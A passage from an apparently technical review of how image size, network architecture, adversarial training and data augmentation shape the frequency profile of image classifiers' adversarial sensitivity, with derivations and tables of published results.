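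The same contrast appeared in networks trained with a penalty for giving different scores to an image and its low-pass filtered version. With the best filter, an SVHN model classified 41% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. Accuracy was 0% with every filter on both CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, a ten-class set of 224×224 images, even though each Small ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

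Image size still matters because it sets the highest frequency an image can contain. An ImageNet model that Yin and colleagues gave only frequencies up to 22 cycles per image lost about 5 points of accuracy, so the other four fifths of the frequency range along each side add little. CIFAR-10 images stop at 16 cycles, within the useful range, so training can make a CIFAR-10 classifier sensitive even to the highest frequencies in its images. A classifier for larger photographs can mostly ignore a wide range of high frequencies.

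Image size does not seem to fully explain why models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different sensitivity profiles. If it did, shrinking ImageNet images should make the profile more like that of CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, trained new models on them and computed the average gradient spectra. They report similar behaviour at the different sizes, with the gradient still concentrated at low and middle frequencies. They present the spectra as pictures, which show the overall shape but not the exact share of the gradient at each frequency. The results suggest that image content accounts for part of the difference between the datasets. They also suggest that the profile depends partly on the pixel grid, because if the gradient stays at the same fraction of the frequency range as the image shrinks, the sensitive frequencies must fall in cycles per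 image.

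## How does the network architecture shape the sensitivity?

Two networks can usually label the same training images perfectly using different frequencies, and their architecture influences which ones they use. On CIFAR-10, networks with small filters are more sensitive to high frequencies than networks with image-wide filters. Vision transformers, which use little convolution, seem to be more vulnerable at low frequencies than convolutional networks, but most of the models compared also differ in their training.

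### Why convolution favours few frequencies

The clearest results concern linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. Such a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\beta\cdot x$, however many layers it has. Fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input, can produce any $\beta$, and so can convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer. The two architectures can represent the same classifiers, so any difference in what they learn comes from the path of gradient descent.

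Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with $L-1$ convolutional layers and a fully connected final layer, where each filter is as wide as the input. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients one frequency at a time, so the coefficient of the whole network at frequency $f$ is a product over its layers:

$$\hat\beta_f=\hat w_{1,f}\,\hat w_{2,f}\cdots\hat w_{L,f}$$

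Once the network separates the training classes, its weights keep growing and only the direction of $\beta$ settles. Gunasekar and colleagues show that it settles where the weights of all layers have the smallest total squared length that still gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The cheapest way to build a coefficient of size $|\hat\beta_f|$ is to share it equally, so that each layer contributes $|\hat\beta_f|^{1/L}$. The squared weights then add up to $L|\hat\beta_f|^{2/L}$, and the network minimises

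$$\sum_f|\hat\beta_f|^{2/L}$$

A fully connected network minimises the ordinary length of $\beta$ at any depth. Suppose that four frequencies give equally strong evidence for the label and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. It can spread this weight equally or put all of it on one frequency:

| Network | Cost with four frequencies | Cost with one frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | 0.25 | 1 |
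| Convolutional, 2 layers | 1 | 1 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 1.59 | 1 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 2 | 1 |

The fully connected network spreads its weight across the four frequencies. For the two-layer convolutional network, the penalty is the same whether the weight is spread out or concentrated, so a slight advantage for one frequency is enough to make the network drop the other three. With more layers, spreading the weight gives a larger penalty than concentrating it, and at great depth the penalty approaches the number of frequencies in use. Depth therefore strengthens the bias toward few frequencies.

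The choice also affects robustness. In the example, the classifier that spreads its weight has twice the $\ell_2$ margin of the one that relies on a single frequency. But if a perturbation can change each Fourier coefficient of the input by at most $\epsilon$, it can change the score by at most $\epsilon\sum_f|\hat\beta_f|$, and the two-layer convolutional network keeps this sum small. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to argue that architecture affects robustness even in linear models.

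The theorem covers two classes that a linear classifier can separate, filters that wrap around the edges of the input, and an exponential loss that training drives to zero. It also assumes that the weights and gradients converge in direction and that the phases of the coefficients converge. With more than two layers, it guarantees only a point where no small change lowers the sum to first order, which may not be the best solution. It concerns only the number of frequencies, not whether they are low or high. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the result to linear networks built around symmetries other than shifts, and lists small filters, nonlinear networks and more than two classes as open problems.

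### Do small filters push sensitivity upwards?

The filters in practical networks are usually only a few pixels wide. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that this biases networks towards high frequencies because, by the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, averaging three neighbouring pixels in a row of 32 leaves 80% of the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles and a third of the amplitude of one with 16 cycles. A filter that passes only the lowest few frequencies has to be much wider.

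Their theorem for linear networks states that concentrating each filter's energy in fewer pixels raises the share of high frequencies in the combined filter. The proof uses a fixed set of pixels $S$ and a band of low frequencies $\Omega$. For any filter, the share of its length outside $S$ plus the share outside $\Omega$ is at least some constant, so the minimum share outside $\Omega$ rises as the share outside $S$ falls.

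This proves less than the theorem states, because the minimum can rise while the actual share falls. For example, an image-wide filter that alternates between +1 and −1 has all its energy at the highest frequency. Cropping it to a single pixel spreads its energy evenly over the spectrum, so most of it moves to lower frequencies.

The step from one filter to several layers also fails. According to the proof, the low-frequency share of the combined filter is at most the product of the individual filters' shares. For example, if two identical filters each multiply a low frequency by 1 and a high one by 0.5, each has a low-frequency share of 0.89, so the combined share should be at most 0.80. But together they multiply the two frequencies by 1 and 0.25, which gives a share of 0.97, because stacking smoothing filters produces a smoother filter. The theorem also leaves out the training images and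 the final fully connected layer, which can amplify any frequency.

Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, work out how the filter width changes the cost of a predictor in two-layer linear networks. With a width of one pixel, the cost is proportional to the ordinary length of $\beta$, so no frequency has an advantage. With a width of two pixels and a row of $D$ pixels, the squared cost is proportional to

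$$\min_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_f\frac{|\hat\beta_f|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi f/D)}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the filter adds neighbouring pixels, and the network can use low frequencies with smaller weights; if it is negative, the filter subtracts them, and the same holds for high frequencies. The sign depends on the training data. For a single training image, the formula gives a low-pass predictor if neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, as they are in photographs, and a high-pass one if they tend to be opposite.

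A small filter therefore doesn't favour high frequencies by itself. But with many images, the direction that best separates the classes can have most of its energy at high frequencies, as in the fully trained linear model earlier. A small filter can then reinforce that direction. This suggests that small filters strengthen whichever end of the spectrum the data already favour, although the formula covers only filters two pixels wide.

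### Experiments with filter size

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3×3 to 32×32 pixels and measured the share of $\beta$'s energy above about 7.5 cycles. This share fell as the filters grew, and the differences between filter sizes were larger with three hidden layers than with one. The results are shown only as curves, without exact figures.

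That experiment added a faint random pattern to the Fourier coefficients of every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. The pattern lay in a ring at 10–20%, 40–50% or 80–90% of the maximum frequency. The test images contain the patterns too, so a network that picks them up can classify those images almost perfectly. The comparison includes locally connected networks, which have small filters but learn separate weights for each position instead of sliding one filter across the image. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers.

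| Network | Low ring | Middle ring | High ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, image-wide filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

These kinds of network reach 35% to 41% accuracy without any pattern, so most of the entries in the last two columns show little or no use of the pattern. Only the network with small shared filters learned the middle and high rings well. With one hidden layer, it reached only 50.0% and 53.6%, so depth matters too.

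The uncertainty principle does not fully explain the convolutional network's preference for high frequencies. It applies equally to the locally connected networks, whose filters are just as small, yet these networks used high frequencies much less. The preference must therefore depend on sharing weights across positions as well as on filter size.

No theorem covers nonlinear networks, so the evidence comes from experiments. In one experiment with ReLU networks, the class pattern occupied a random 10% or 20% of all coefficients. At 10%, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% with small filters, from 52.4% to 87.2% with image-wide filters, and from 48.5% to 54.9% in the fully connected network. The network with image-wide filters reached 87.2% at 10% and 79.5% at 20%, as expected if the preference for few frequencies carries over to nonlinear networks.

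However, that preference doesn't explain why small filters did best. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the sum of the coefficient sizes $\sum_f|\hat\beta_f|$ was about 1,600 with image-wide filters, 2,230 with full connections and 2,620 with small filters. The lengths of $\beta$ were similar, so the network with small filters spread its weight over more frequencies than the other two.

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five datasets in a later version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. They measured the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, for both the weights and adversarial perturbations. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was higher with small shared filters than with image-wide filters. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, behaved differently,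 which the researchers attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information. They describe the effect in their abstract as independent of the training dataset, but these exceptions fit better with the idea that small filters reinforce the useful frequencies already in the data.

### Pooling, striding and aliasing

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers. A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second position, and a pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum. Both can turn fine patterns into coarse ones, an effect known as aliasing.

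If a network keeps every second pixel in a row of 32, the remaining 16 pixels can hold at most 8 cycles. A wave with 14 cycles then takes the same values as a wave with 2, and in general a frequency $f$ above 8 cycles appears as $16-f$. Later layers that respond to a coarse pattern will therefore also respond to a fine wave that an attacker adds to the image.

An anti-aliasing filter blurs the row before the network discards pixels. Average pooling does this to some extent because it averages neighbours first, and a wider blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 does it more thoroughly:

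| Original wave | Appears as | Amplitude left after averaging two pixels | Amplitude left after the wider blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cycles | 2 cycles | 20% | 4% |
| 10 cycles | 6 cycles | 56% | 31% |
| 6 cycles | 6 cycles | 83% | 69% |
| 2 cycles | 2 cycles | 98% | 96% |

The wider blur should make a network less sensitive to the highest frequencies, but it also weakens waves that would have survived without aliasing. It does not block fine waves completely, because a ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave and leaves a positive average, a coarse signal that passes through any blur placed after it.

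### Testing an architecture on neutral data

The group that measured margins in DCT bands also devised a test of the architecture itself. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, made two-class datasets of 32×32 grey images of the form

$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w$$

Here $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $v$ is a single Fourier wave. The noise $w$ is equally strong in every direction except $v$, where there is none. There is one such dataset for each wave, with 10,000 training images, $\epsilon=1$ and noise of standard deviation 3. The datasets differ only in the choice of $v$, so if a network learns some of them more easily than others, the cause must be the network or its training.

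A linear classifier can solve all of these tasks, but VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks generalised well only for some frequencies, even though they fitted almost all of their training images. Logistic regression beat them. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy became about equal across frequencies. Removing pooling increases the networks' capacity, so the bias does not come from their having too many parameters.

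Pooling can create this bias in two ways. First, aliasing mixes the informative wave with noise from other frequencies. In the row of 32 pixels with average pooling, a wave with 2 cycles keeps 98% of its amplitude and picks up noise from 14 cycles at 20%. A wave with 14 cycles keeps 20% and picks up noise from 2 cycles at 98%. If signal and noise are as strong as in the images of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the formula they derive gives the best possible classifier of the pooled rows an accuracy of 95% for the 2-cycle wave and 53% for the 14-cycle wave.

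A convolution before the pooling layer could remove the noise, so pooling need not lose information. But pooling still affects how fast the network learns. In a linear model of pooling, the researchers show that a signal's influence on training is proportional to the squared response of the pooling filter at the signal's frequency. Gradient descent would therefore learn the 14-cycle wave much more slowly than the 2-cycle wave.

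Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues find a network's preferred directions from its input gradient at random initial weights, which avoids training it on thousands of datasets. They average the products of the gradient's components over many initialisations to get the matrix $\mathbb E[\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^{\mathsf T}]$. Its eigenvectors, ranked by eigenvalue, are the neural anisotropy directions. The ranking shows which directions hold the most gradient energy before training. For the linear model of pooling, the directions are Fourier waves, and the energy at each one is proportional to the squared response of the pooling filter. In the example, the energy is about 25 times as large at 2 cycles as at 14.

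The pattern is less regular in real networks. The directions of a ResNet-18 look like combs of separate spikes in the spectrum, and those of a DenseNet-121 do not run in order from low to high frequency. The combs may come from aliasing, since frequencies that fold onto each other are regularly spaced. Test accuracy on the synthetic data fell steadily with a direction's rank, but had not fallen steadily with frequency.

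These directions also affect what networks learn from photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a weak signal that revealed its label, then tested a ResNet-18 on images without the signal. When the signal lay along one of the first directions, the network relied on it and ignored most other features, so test accuracy was very low. When the signal lay along one of the last directions, the network learned almost as if it were absent.

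In another test, they reversed the order of the directions in all CIFAR-10 images, which rotates the data without losing information. Convolutional networks still fitted the training images but did much worse on the test images. This supports the suspicion that part of the lower accuracy on frequency-reversed ImageNet came from the architecture.

The experiments show which features a network picks up, so they are only indirect evidence about its sensitivity. But in the group's earlier margin measurements, decision boundaries lay close to the images mainly along the directions a network uses. If that holds generally, an architecture that favours certain directions will also tend to be more sensitive along them.

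### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector with the same linear map, and then applies attention layers, which update each patch's vector using information from all the others. The patch step is equivalent to a convolution with a large stride, but the rest of the network has no filters that slide across the image.

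Of the comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks, the one by Ortega Caro and colleagues comes closest to matching their training. They trained ViTs with patches of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 pixels to 78% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and stopped training a ResNet-18 near 80%. They then attacked each network using projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The perturbations for all three ViTs had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations, while replacing the shared patch map with separate weights for each position led to even lower frequencies.

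Stopping the ResNet early probably weakened the contrast, because its perturbations moved to higher frequencies as training continued. The architecture changed only the frequencies of the perturbations, and the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all of these networks.

ImageNet models show a similar difference. Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2024), attacked ready-made models by changing pixels, the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, or their phases. The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was the strongest against two ViTs and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within windows. At high success rates, the transformers withstood pixel attacks at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to magnitude and phase attacks. The order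 changed for weaker perturbations, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 45 to 50 decibels. On a 224×224 image, 45 decibels corresponds to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 2.2.

Kim and colleagues report that transformers are particularly vulnerable to phase perturbations concentrated at low frequencies. Some of that concentration comes from the method, because a small phase shift changes a Fourier coefficient in proportion to the coefficient's magnitude, and a photograph's largest coefficients are at low frequencies. This can't explain the difference between the two types of network, however, since the attack was the same for both.

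The ResNets had trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while most of the transformers had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. Kim and colleagues found similar trends among models trained only on the smaller set, which controls for the data but not for the training recipe. The recipe can matter a good deal, even within one architecture. DeiT-S, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, behaved more like the ResNets than the other transformers did. When trained without the imitation, it was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the ViTs.

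Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without frequency limits, then passed the adversarial images through a low-pass filter that they gradually widened. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks first rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the filter let in the higher frequencies of the perturbation. With only the lowest frequencies, these networks were about equally accurate on filtered adversarial and filtered ordinary images. The transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the adversarial images at low and middle frequencies.

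This test filters a finished attack, so, like others of its kind, it may understate how effective an attack limited to low frequencies could be. The setup description includes attack budgets and datasets but not the standard models' pretraining or training recipe, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Nie and colleagues found that the CLIP encoders they tested, which are also transformers, were most vulnerable at mid-to-high frequencies. A transformer architecture is evidently not enough to make a model most vulnerable at low frequencies, although differences in training and in how damage was measured may explain part of the contrast.

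In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) study how frequency information passes through a transformer. They took two CLIP encoders and DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels or captions, and kept all weights fixed. For 10,000 images from each of two photograph collections, ImageNet and COCO, they computed the share of each image's energy in 12 frequency bands. They fitted linear models to predict these shares from the vectors at different depths. A high correlation between the predicted and true shares means that the information is easy to read out at that depth.

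In all bands, the correlation was lowest just after the patch step, highest in the middle of the network and lower again at the output. At most the second half of the network fits earlier work that describes attention as a low-pass operation, removing more of the high frequencies with each layer. The low starting values are partly due to the method. Energy depends on the square of the pixel values, but the vector that Kitessa and Zhao read at the first stage is an average of linear functions of the patches, and a linear model cannot compute a square from it.

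The loss of information near the output also depends on the model. In CLIP, the final projection into the space shared by images and captions lost no more information than a random projection to the same size would. In DINOv2, the step from the average over patches to the single summary vector lost information across the spectrum. All three models are transformers, so the study doesn't compare them with convolutional networks. It measures how much the vectors reveal about an image's spectrum, which may not match how far a small perturbation at each frequency would move the prediction.

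## How do adversarial training and data augmentation move the sensitivity?

Training on noisy or adversarially perturbed images makes a classifier less sensitive to high frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 it also makes the classifier less robust to changes at the very lowest ones. Researchers have therefore tried to make networks robust by steering them towards low frequencies. The results have mostly been disappointing, because a network that uses only low frequencies can be as easy to attack as a standard one.

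### Noise and the two-band classifier

The linear classifier in the section on training images had a weight of 1 on a low-frequency coefficient and 20 on a high-frequency one, because the images hardly varied in the high band. Suppose that training now adds an independent random number with variance 0.1 to every pixel. This noise has the same variance at every frequency, so the best weight in each band becomes

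$$w=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2+0.1}$$

The variance rises by a tenth in the low band, from 1 to 1.1, and 41-fold in the high band, from 0.0025 to 0.1025.

| Quantity | Clean training images | Noisy training images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the low band | 1 | 0.91 |
| Weight on the high band | 20 | 0.49 |
| High band's share of gradient energy | 99.75% | 22% |
| Low-band change that flips an average image | 1 | 0.51 |
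| High-band change that flips an average image | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 76% | 70% |

The noise hides the small class difference in the high band, so the classifier mostly stops using that band and becomes about 19 times as hard to attack there. It becomes easier to attack in the low band, where half the previous change is now enough to flip the label, even though the weight there has slightly decreased. This is because the high band used to supply half of an average image's score, and without that contribution the score is closer to the point where the label changes. Clean accuracy falls for the same reason.

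### From noise to adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random noise with perturbations computed against the model as it trains, usually by projected gradient descent. Against a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ on every image. The classifier that makes the fewest errors under this attack has weights proportional to $\Delta/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ grows with $\varepsilon$. In the two-band example, $\varepsilon=0.052$ gives $\lambda=0.1$, so adversarial training produces the same classifier as training with noise of variance 0.1. Under that attack, this classifier labels 68% of images correctly, compared with 49% for the original classifier.

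The adversarial perturbation achieves this with a much smaller change to the image. Noise of variance 0.1 has a typical length of 0.45 over the two coefficients, almost nine times the adversarial budget. Most of that length is in directions that do the classifier little harm.

The equivalence depends on the classifier being linear, because the worst direction is then the same for every image. In a neural network the worst direction differs between images and changes as the weights change, and random noise rarely points close to it. Krishnamachari and colleagues compared adversarial training with Gaussian noise training on ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, measuring the share of gradient energy at each frequency. Gaussian noise shifted the energy only slightly towards low frequencies, while adversarial training made the models most sensitive to low frequencies on all three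 datasets.

The gap was similar on CIFAR-10 test images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 5 cycles, where the standard model's accuracy was 18.6%, the noise-trained model's 19.5% and the adversarially trained model's 67.5%. The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, or a length of about 5.5 over a whole image, while the adversarial perturbations had a length of at most 1.

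The analogy is also looser under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which does not split by frequency, so the formula with $\lambda$ no longer applies.

### Gains against noise, losses against fog

Yin and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with Gaussian noise, drawing its strength at random for each batch, and another with adversarial perturbations. In heat maps made with waves of norm 4, both models were far more robust than the standard model at higher frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. A ResNet-50 trained with noise on ImageNet showed the same pattern with waves of norm 15.7.

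Noise training seems to have a much larger effect in these heat maps than in the gradient profiles. Both results can be correct, because a profile shows only each frequency's share of the gradient. If noise training shrinks the gradient at all frequencies by a similar factor, the profile barely changes while the error rates fall.

The standard model made less than half as many errors as the other two under noise of at most one cycle along each side of the image, which is the clearest sign that the other two lost robustness at low frequencies. That noise had norm 8 and included shifts in overall brightness. If each colour channel received the full norm, as the description suggests, the noise typically changed a pixel value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test therefore concerns strong, smooth changes in light and colour, and gives little evidence about small perturbations.

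Fog and contrast changes are also mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five levels.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
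| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. That loss of about 30 points is much larger than the 5 points in the table. The models evidently differed, since the earlier standard model was more accurate at the highest severity than Yin and colleagues' standard model was on average over all five severities.

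Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the metric. It raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 77% to 81%. The benchmark's score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors on each corruption by the standard model's errors before averaging. On that score, adversarial training was 8% worse than standard training, because it more than doubled the errors on brightness and fog, which the standard model handled well.

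Filters reproduce much of the trade-off without any noise. The CIFAR-10 model that received only frequencies up to 7 cycles along each side had higher accuracy on glass blur, up from 56.8% to 87.7%, but lower accuracy on contrast, down from 82.3% to 69.2%. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter that discarded less than 1% of the coefficients had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowering it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

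### AutoAugment and fog noise

AutoAugment is a set of image transformations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations because they overlap with the benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, the model trained with the remaining transformations beat the standard model on every corruption except pixelation, and its mean corruption error was 36% lower. On corrupted ImageNet images, it had an average accuracy of 58.8%, the highest of the models they compared. The standard model averaged 50.9% and the noise-trained model 57.4%. The AutoAugment model's heat map had the largest area of low error around the centre, but at some frequencies the model was still worse than the standard one.

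Although high-frequency noise can protect a model against high-frequency corruptions, low-frequency noise did not protect a CIFAR-10 model against fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. Yin and colleagues measured how much fog typically changes an image at each frequency, then trained a model with random noise of matching strength at each frequency. This "fog noise" made the model more robust to low-frequency waves in the heat map, but less accurate on real fog at every level of severity. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe.

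Yin and colleagues suspect that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content in photographs is at low frequencies. There may be a related problem. In the two-band classifier, noise of variance 1 in the low band alone would halve the weight there and leave the high band's weight at 20, so the classifier would rely even more on fine detail, which fog also washes out. Fog noise also matches only the size of the change at each frequency, not how the waves combine into a bright haze or how the haze relates to the picture behind it. A heat map that shows robustness at a corruption's frequencies is therefore not enough to predict robustness to the corruption.

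### Where attacks on robust models concentrate

The frequency content of adversarial perturbations depends on the model they target. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are, while those against the standard model were spread evenly across frequencies. Huang and colleagues found the same shift towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

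When they filtered those perturbations, the low-frequency part did nearly all the damage to robust models on the two CIFAR datasets, while on Tiny ImageNet the high-frequency part also did some. Their heat maps also show that robust models are less sensitive than standard ones at most frequencies and remain sensitive mainly at low ones. A low-frequency spectrum thus means that the easiest remaining attacks are at low frequencies, and the model can still be harder to attack overall.

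The norm of the training budget has a smaller effect. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared ImageNet models trained against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with budgets chosen to give similar clean accuracy, on high-pass and low-pass filtered images from 16 broad classes. The table shows accuracy for an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

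| Network and training | High-pass images | Low-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 32.7% | 37.7% |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 24.1% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 25.9% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, standard | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 41.0% |
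| Wide ResNet-50-2, $\ell_\infty$ | 30.9% | 38.1% |

Both kinds of training made all three networks less accurate on high-pass images, and $\ell_2$ training reduced accuracy more than $\ell_\infty$ training. On low-pass images, the $\ell_2$ models were 2 to 3 points more accurate than the $\ell_\infty$ models, but only for the two larger networks. The larger high-pass drop from $\ell_2$ training is surprising because attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget tend to contain more high-frequency content, so training against them might be expected to discourage the use of high frequencies more. The researchers matched the budgets only by clean accuracy, so a difference in effective strength could also contribute.

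Transformers lost far more. XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, classified 69.8% of the high-pass images correctly after standard training and 37.0% after $\ell_\infty$ training.

Gavrikov and colleagues explain these losses differently. Adversarial examples have almost the same spectrum as the photographs they come from, so adversarial training trains a network further on that spectrum and may hurt its accuracy on images with a different one. Both this explanation and the low-frequency one predict the drop on images with reduced contrast, where the Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 35.6% or below. On low-pass images, the mismatch in spectra should hurt accuracy, whereas reliance on low frequencies should help. The ResNets' accuracy on those images changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction, which supports neither explanation strongly.

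### Steering a network's frequencies directly

Fourier regularisation, a method by Krishnamachari and colleagues, adds a penalty on the network's gradient profile to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of gradient energy at $k$ cycles and $N$ is the image width in pixels. This version makes the network favour low frequencies. Other versions penalise different bands or reward an even spread. The penalty contains a gradient, so each training step needs an extra backward pass.

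On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=0.5$, the low-frequency version raised accuracy on images containing only frequencies up to 5 cycles to 78.3%, as intended. This was higher than after adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. On 25 classes of ImageNet, the even-spread version raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 88.5%.

On those 25 classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 13.7% of foggy images and 18.5% of low-contrast images correctly, against 44.6% and 40.9% for the standard model. With the low-frequency penalty at $\lambda=1$, accuracy was 46.7% and 46.6%. Sensitivity can therefore shift to low frequencies, which here means below about 37 cycles, without reducing robustness to fog and low contrast. Either something else about adversarial training must contribute to the drop in accuracy, or the shift it causes must reach much lower frequencies.

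Other methods add a frequency preference to adversarial training. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, insert a module after each stage of a network. It splits the stage's output $x$ into a low-pass part $\hat x$ and the remainder, and recombines them:

$$\alpha\hat x+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat x)$$

The network learns a value of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. During training, the filter's cut-off falls from half of the spectrum to an eighth. The robustness tests used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 47.4% to 49.3% but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.2 points. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, accuracy under attack rose by 0.4 points.

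Their comparison of fixed values of $\alpha$ suggests that little of the gain comes from the frequency preference. At $\alpha=0.5$ the module halves the signal and leaves its balance of frequencies unchanged. With that setting, a CIFAR-10 network was 53.9% accurate under projected gradient descent, against 54.8% with learned weights and 53.2% at $\alpha=0.1$, which favours high frequencies. Changing the cut-off had a larger effect. Lowering it from half of the spectrum to an eighth raised accuracy under the same attack from 52.3% to 55.3%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 50.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

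Huang and colleagues use a penalty that makes the Fourier transform of a network's output similar for an image and its adversarial version. The penalty improved accuracy under attack by 1.1 to 3.9 points over ordinary adversarial training. According to Bu and colleagues, the transform runs over the list of class scores. If so, its frequencies are not spatial, and the gain is not evidence about which parts of an image a robust network uses.

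### Does the low-frequency shift cause the robustness?

Relying on low frequencies alone does not make a network robust. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images classified 92.0% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.05% under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 82.0% of ordinary images correctly and 51.7% under the same attack. The perturbations against the low-pass network shifted into the low-frequency band it used.

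A small change to the two-band classifier can reproduce this failure. Suppose the low band also contains a second, faint coefficient, with the same class difference and variance as the high one. A classifier trained on low-pass images would give it a weight of 20, and an attacker could exploit it with a change of only 0.05. A classifier is fragile when it puts a large weight on a direction in which images hardly vary. Such directions are common at high frequencies, but the low band of a CIFAR-10 image still has 768 coefficients, and combinations of them can be faint too. Training with noise or adversarial perturbations reduces the weight on faint directions at any frequency, whereas a low-pass filter removes only those above its cut-off.

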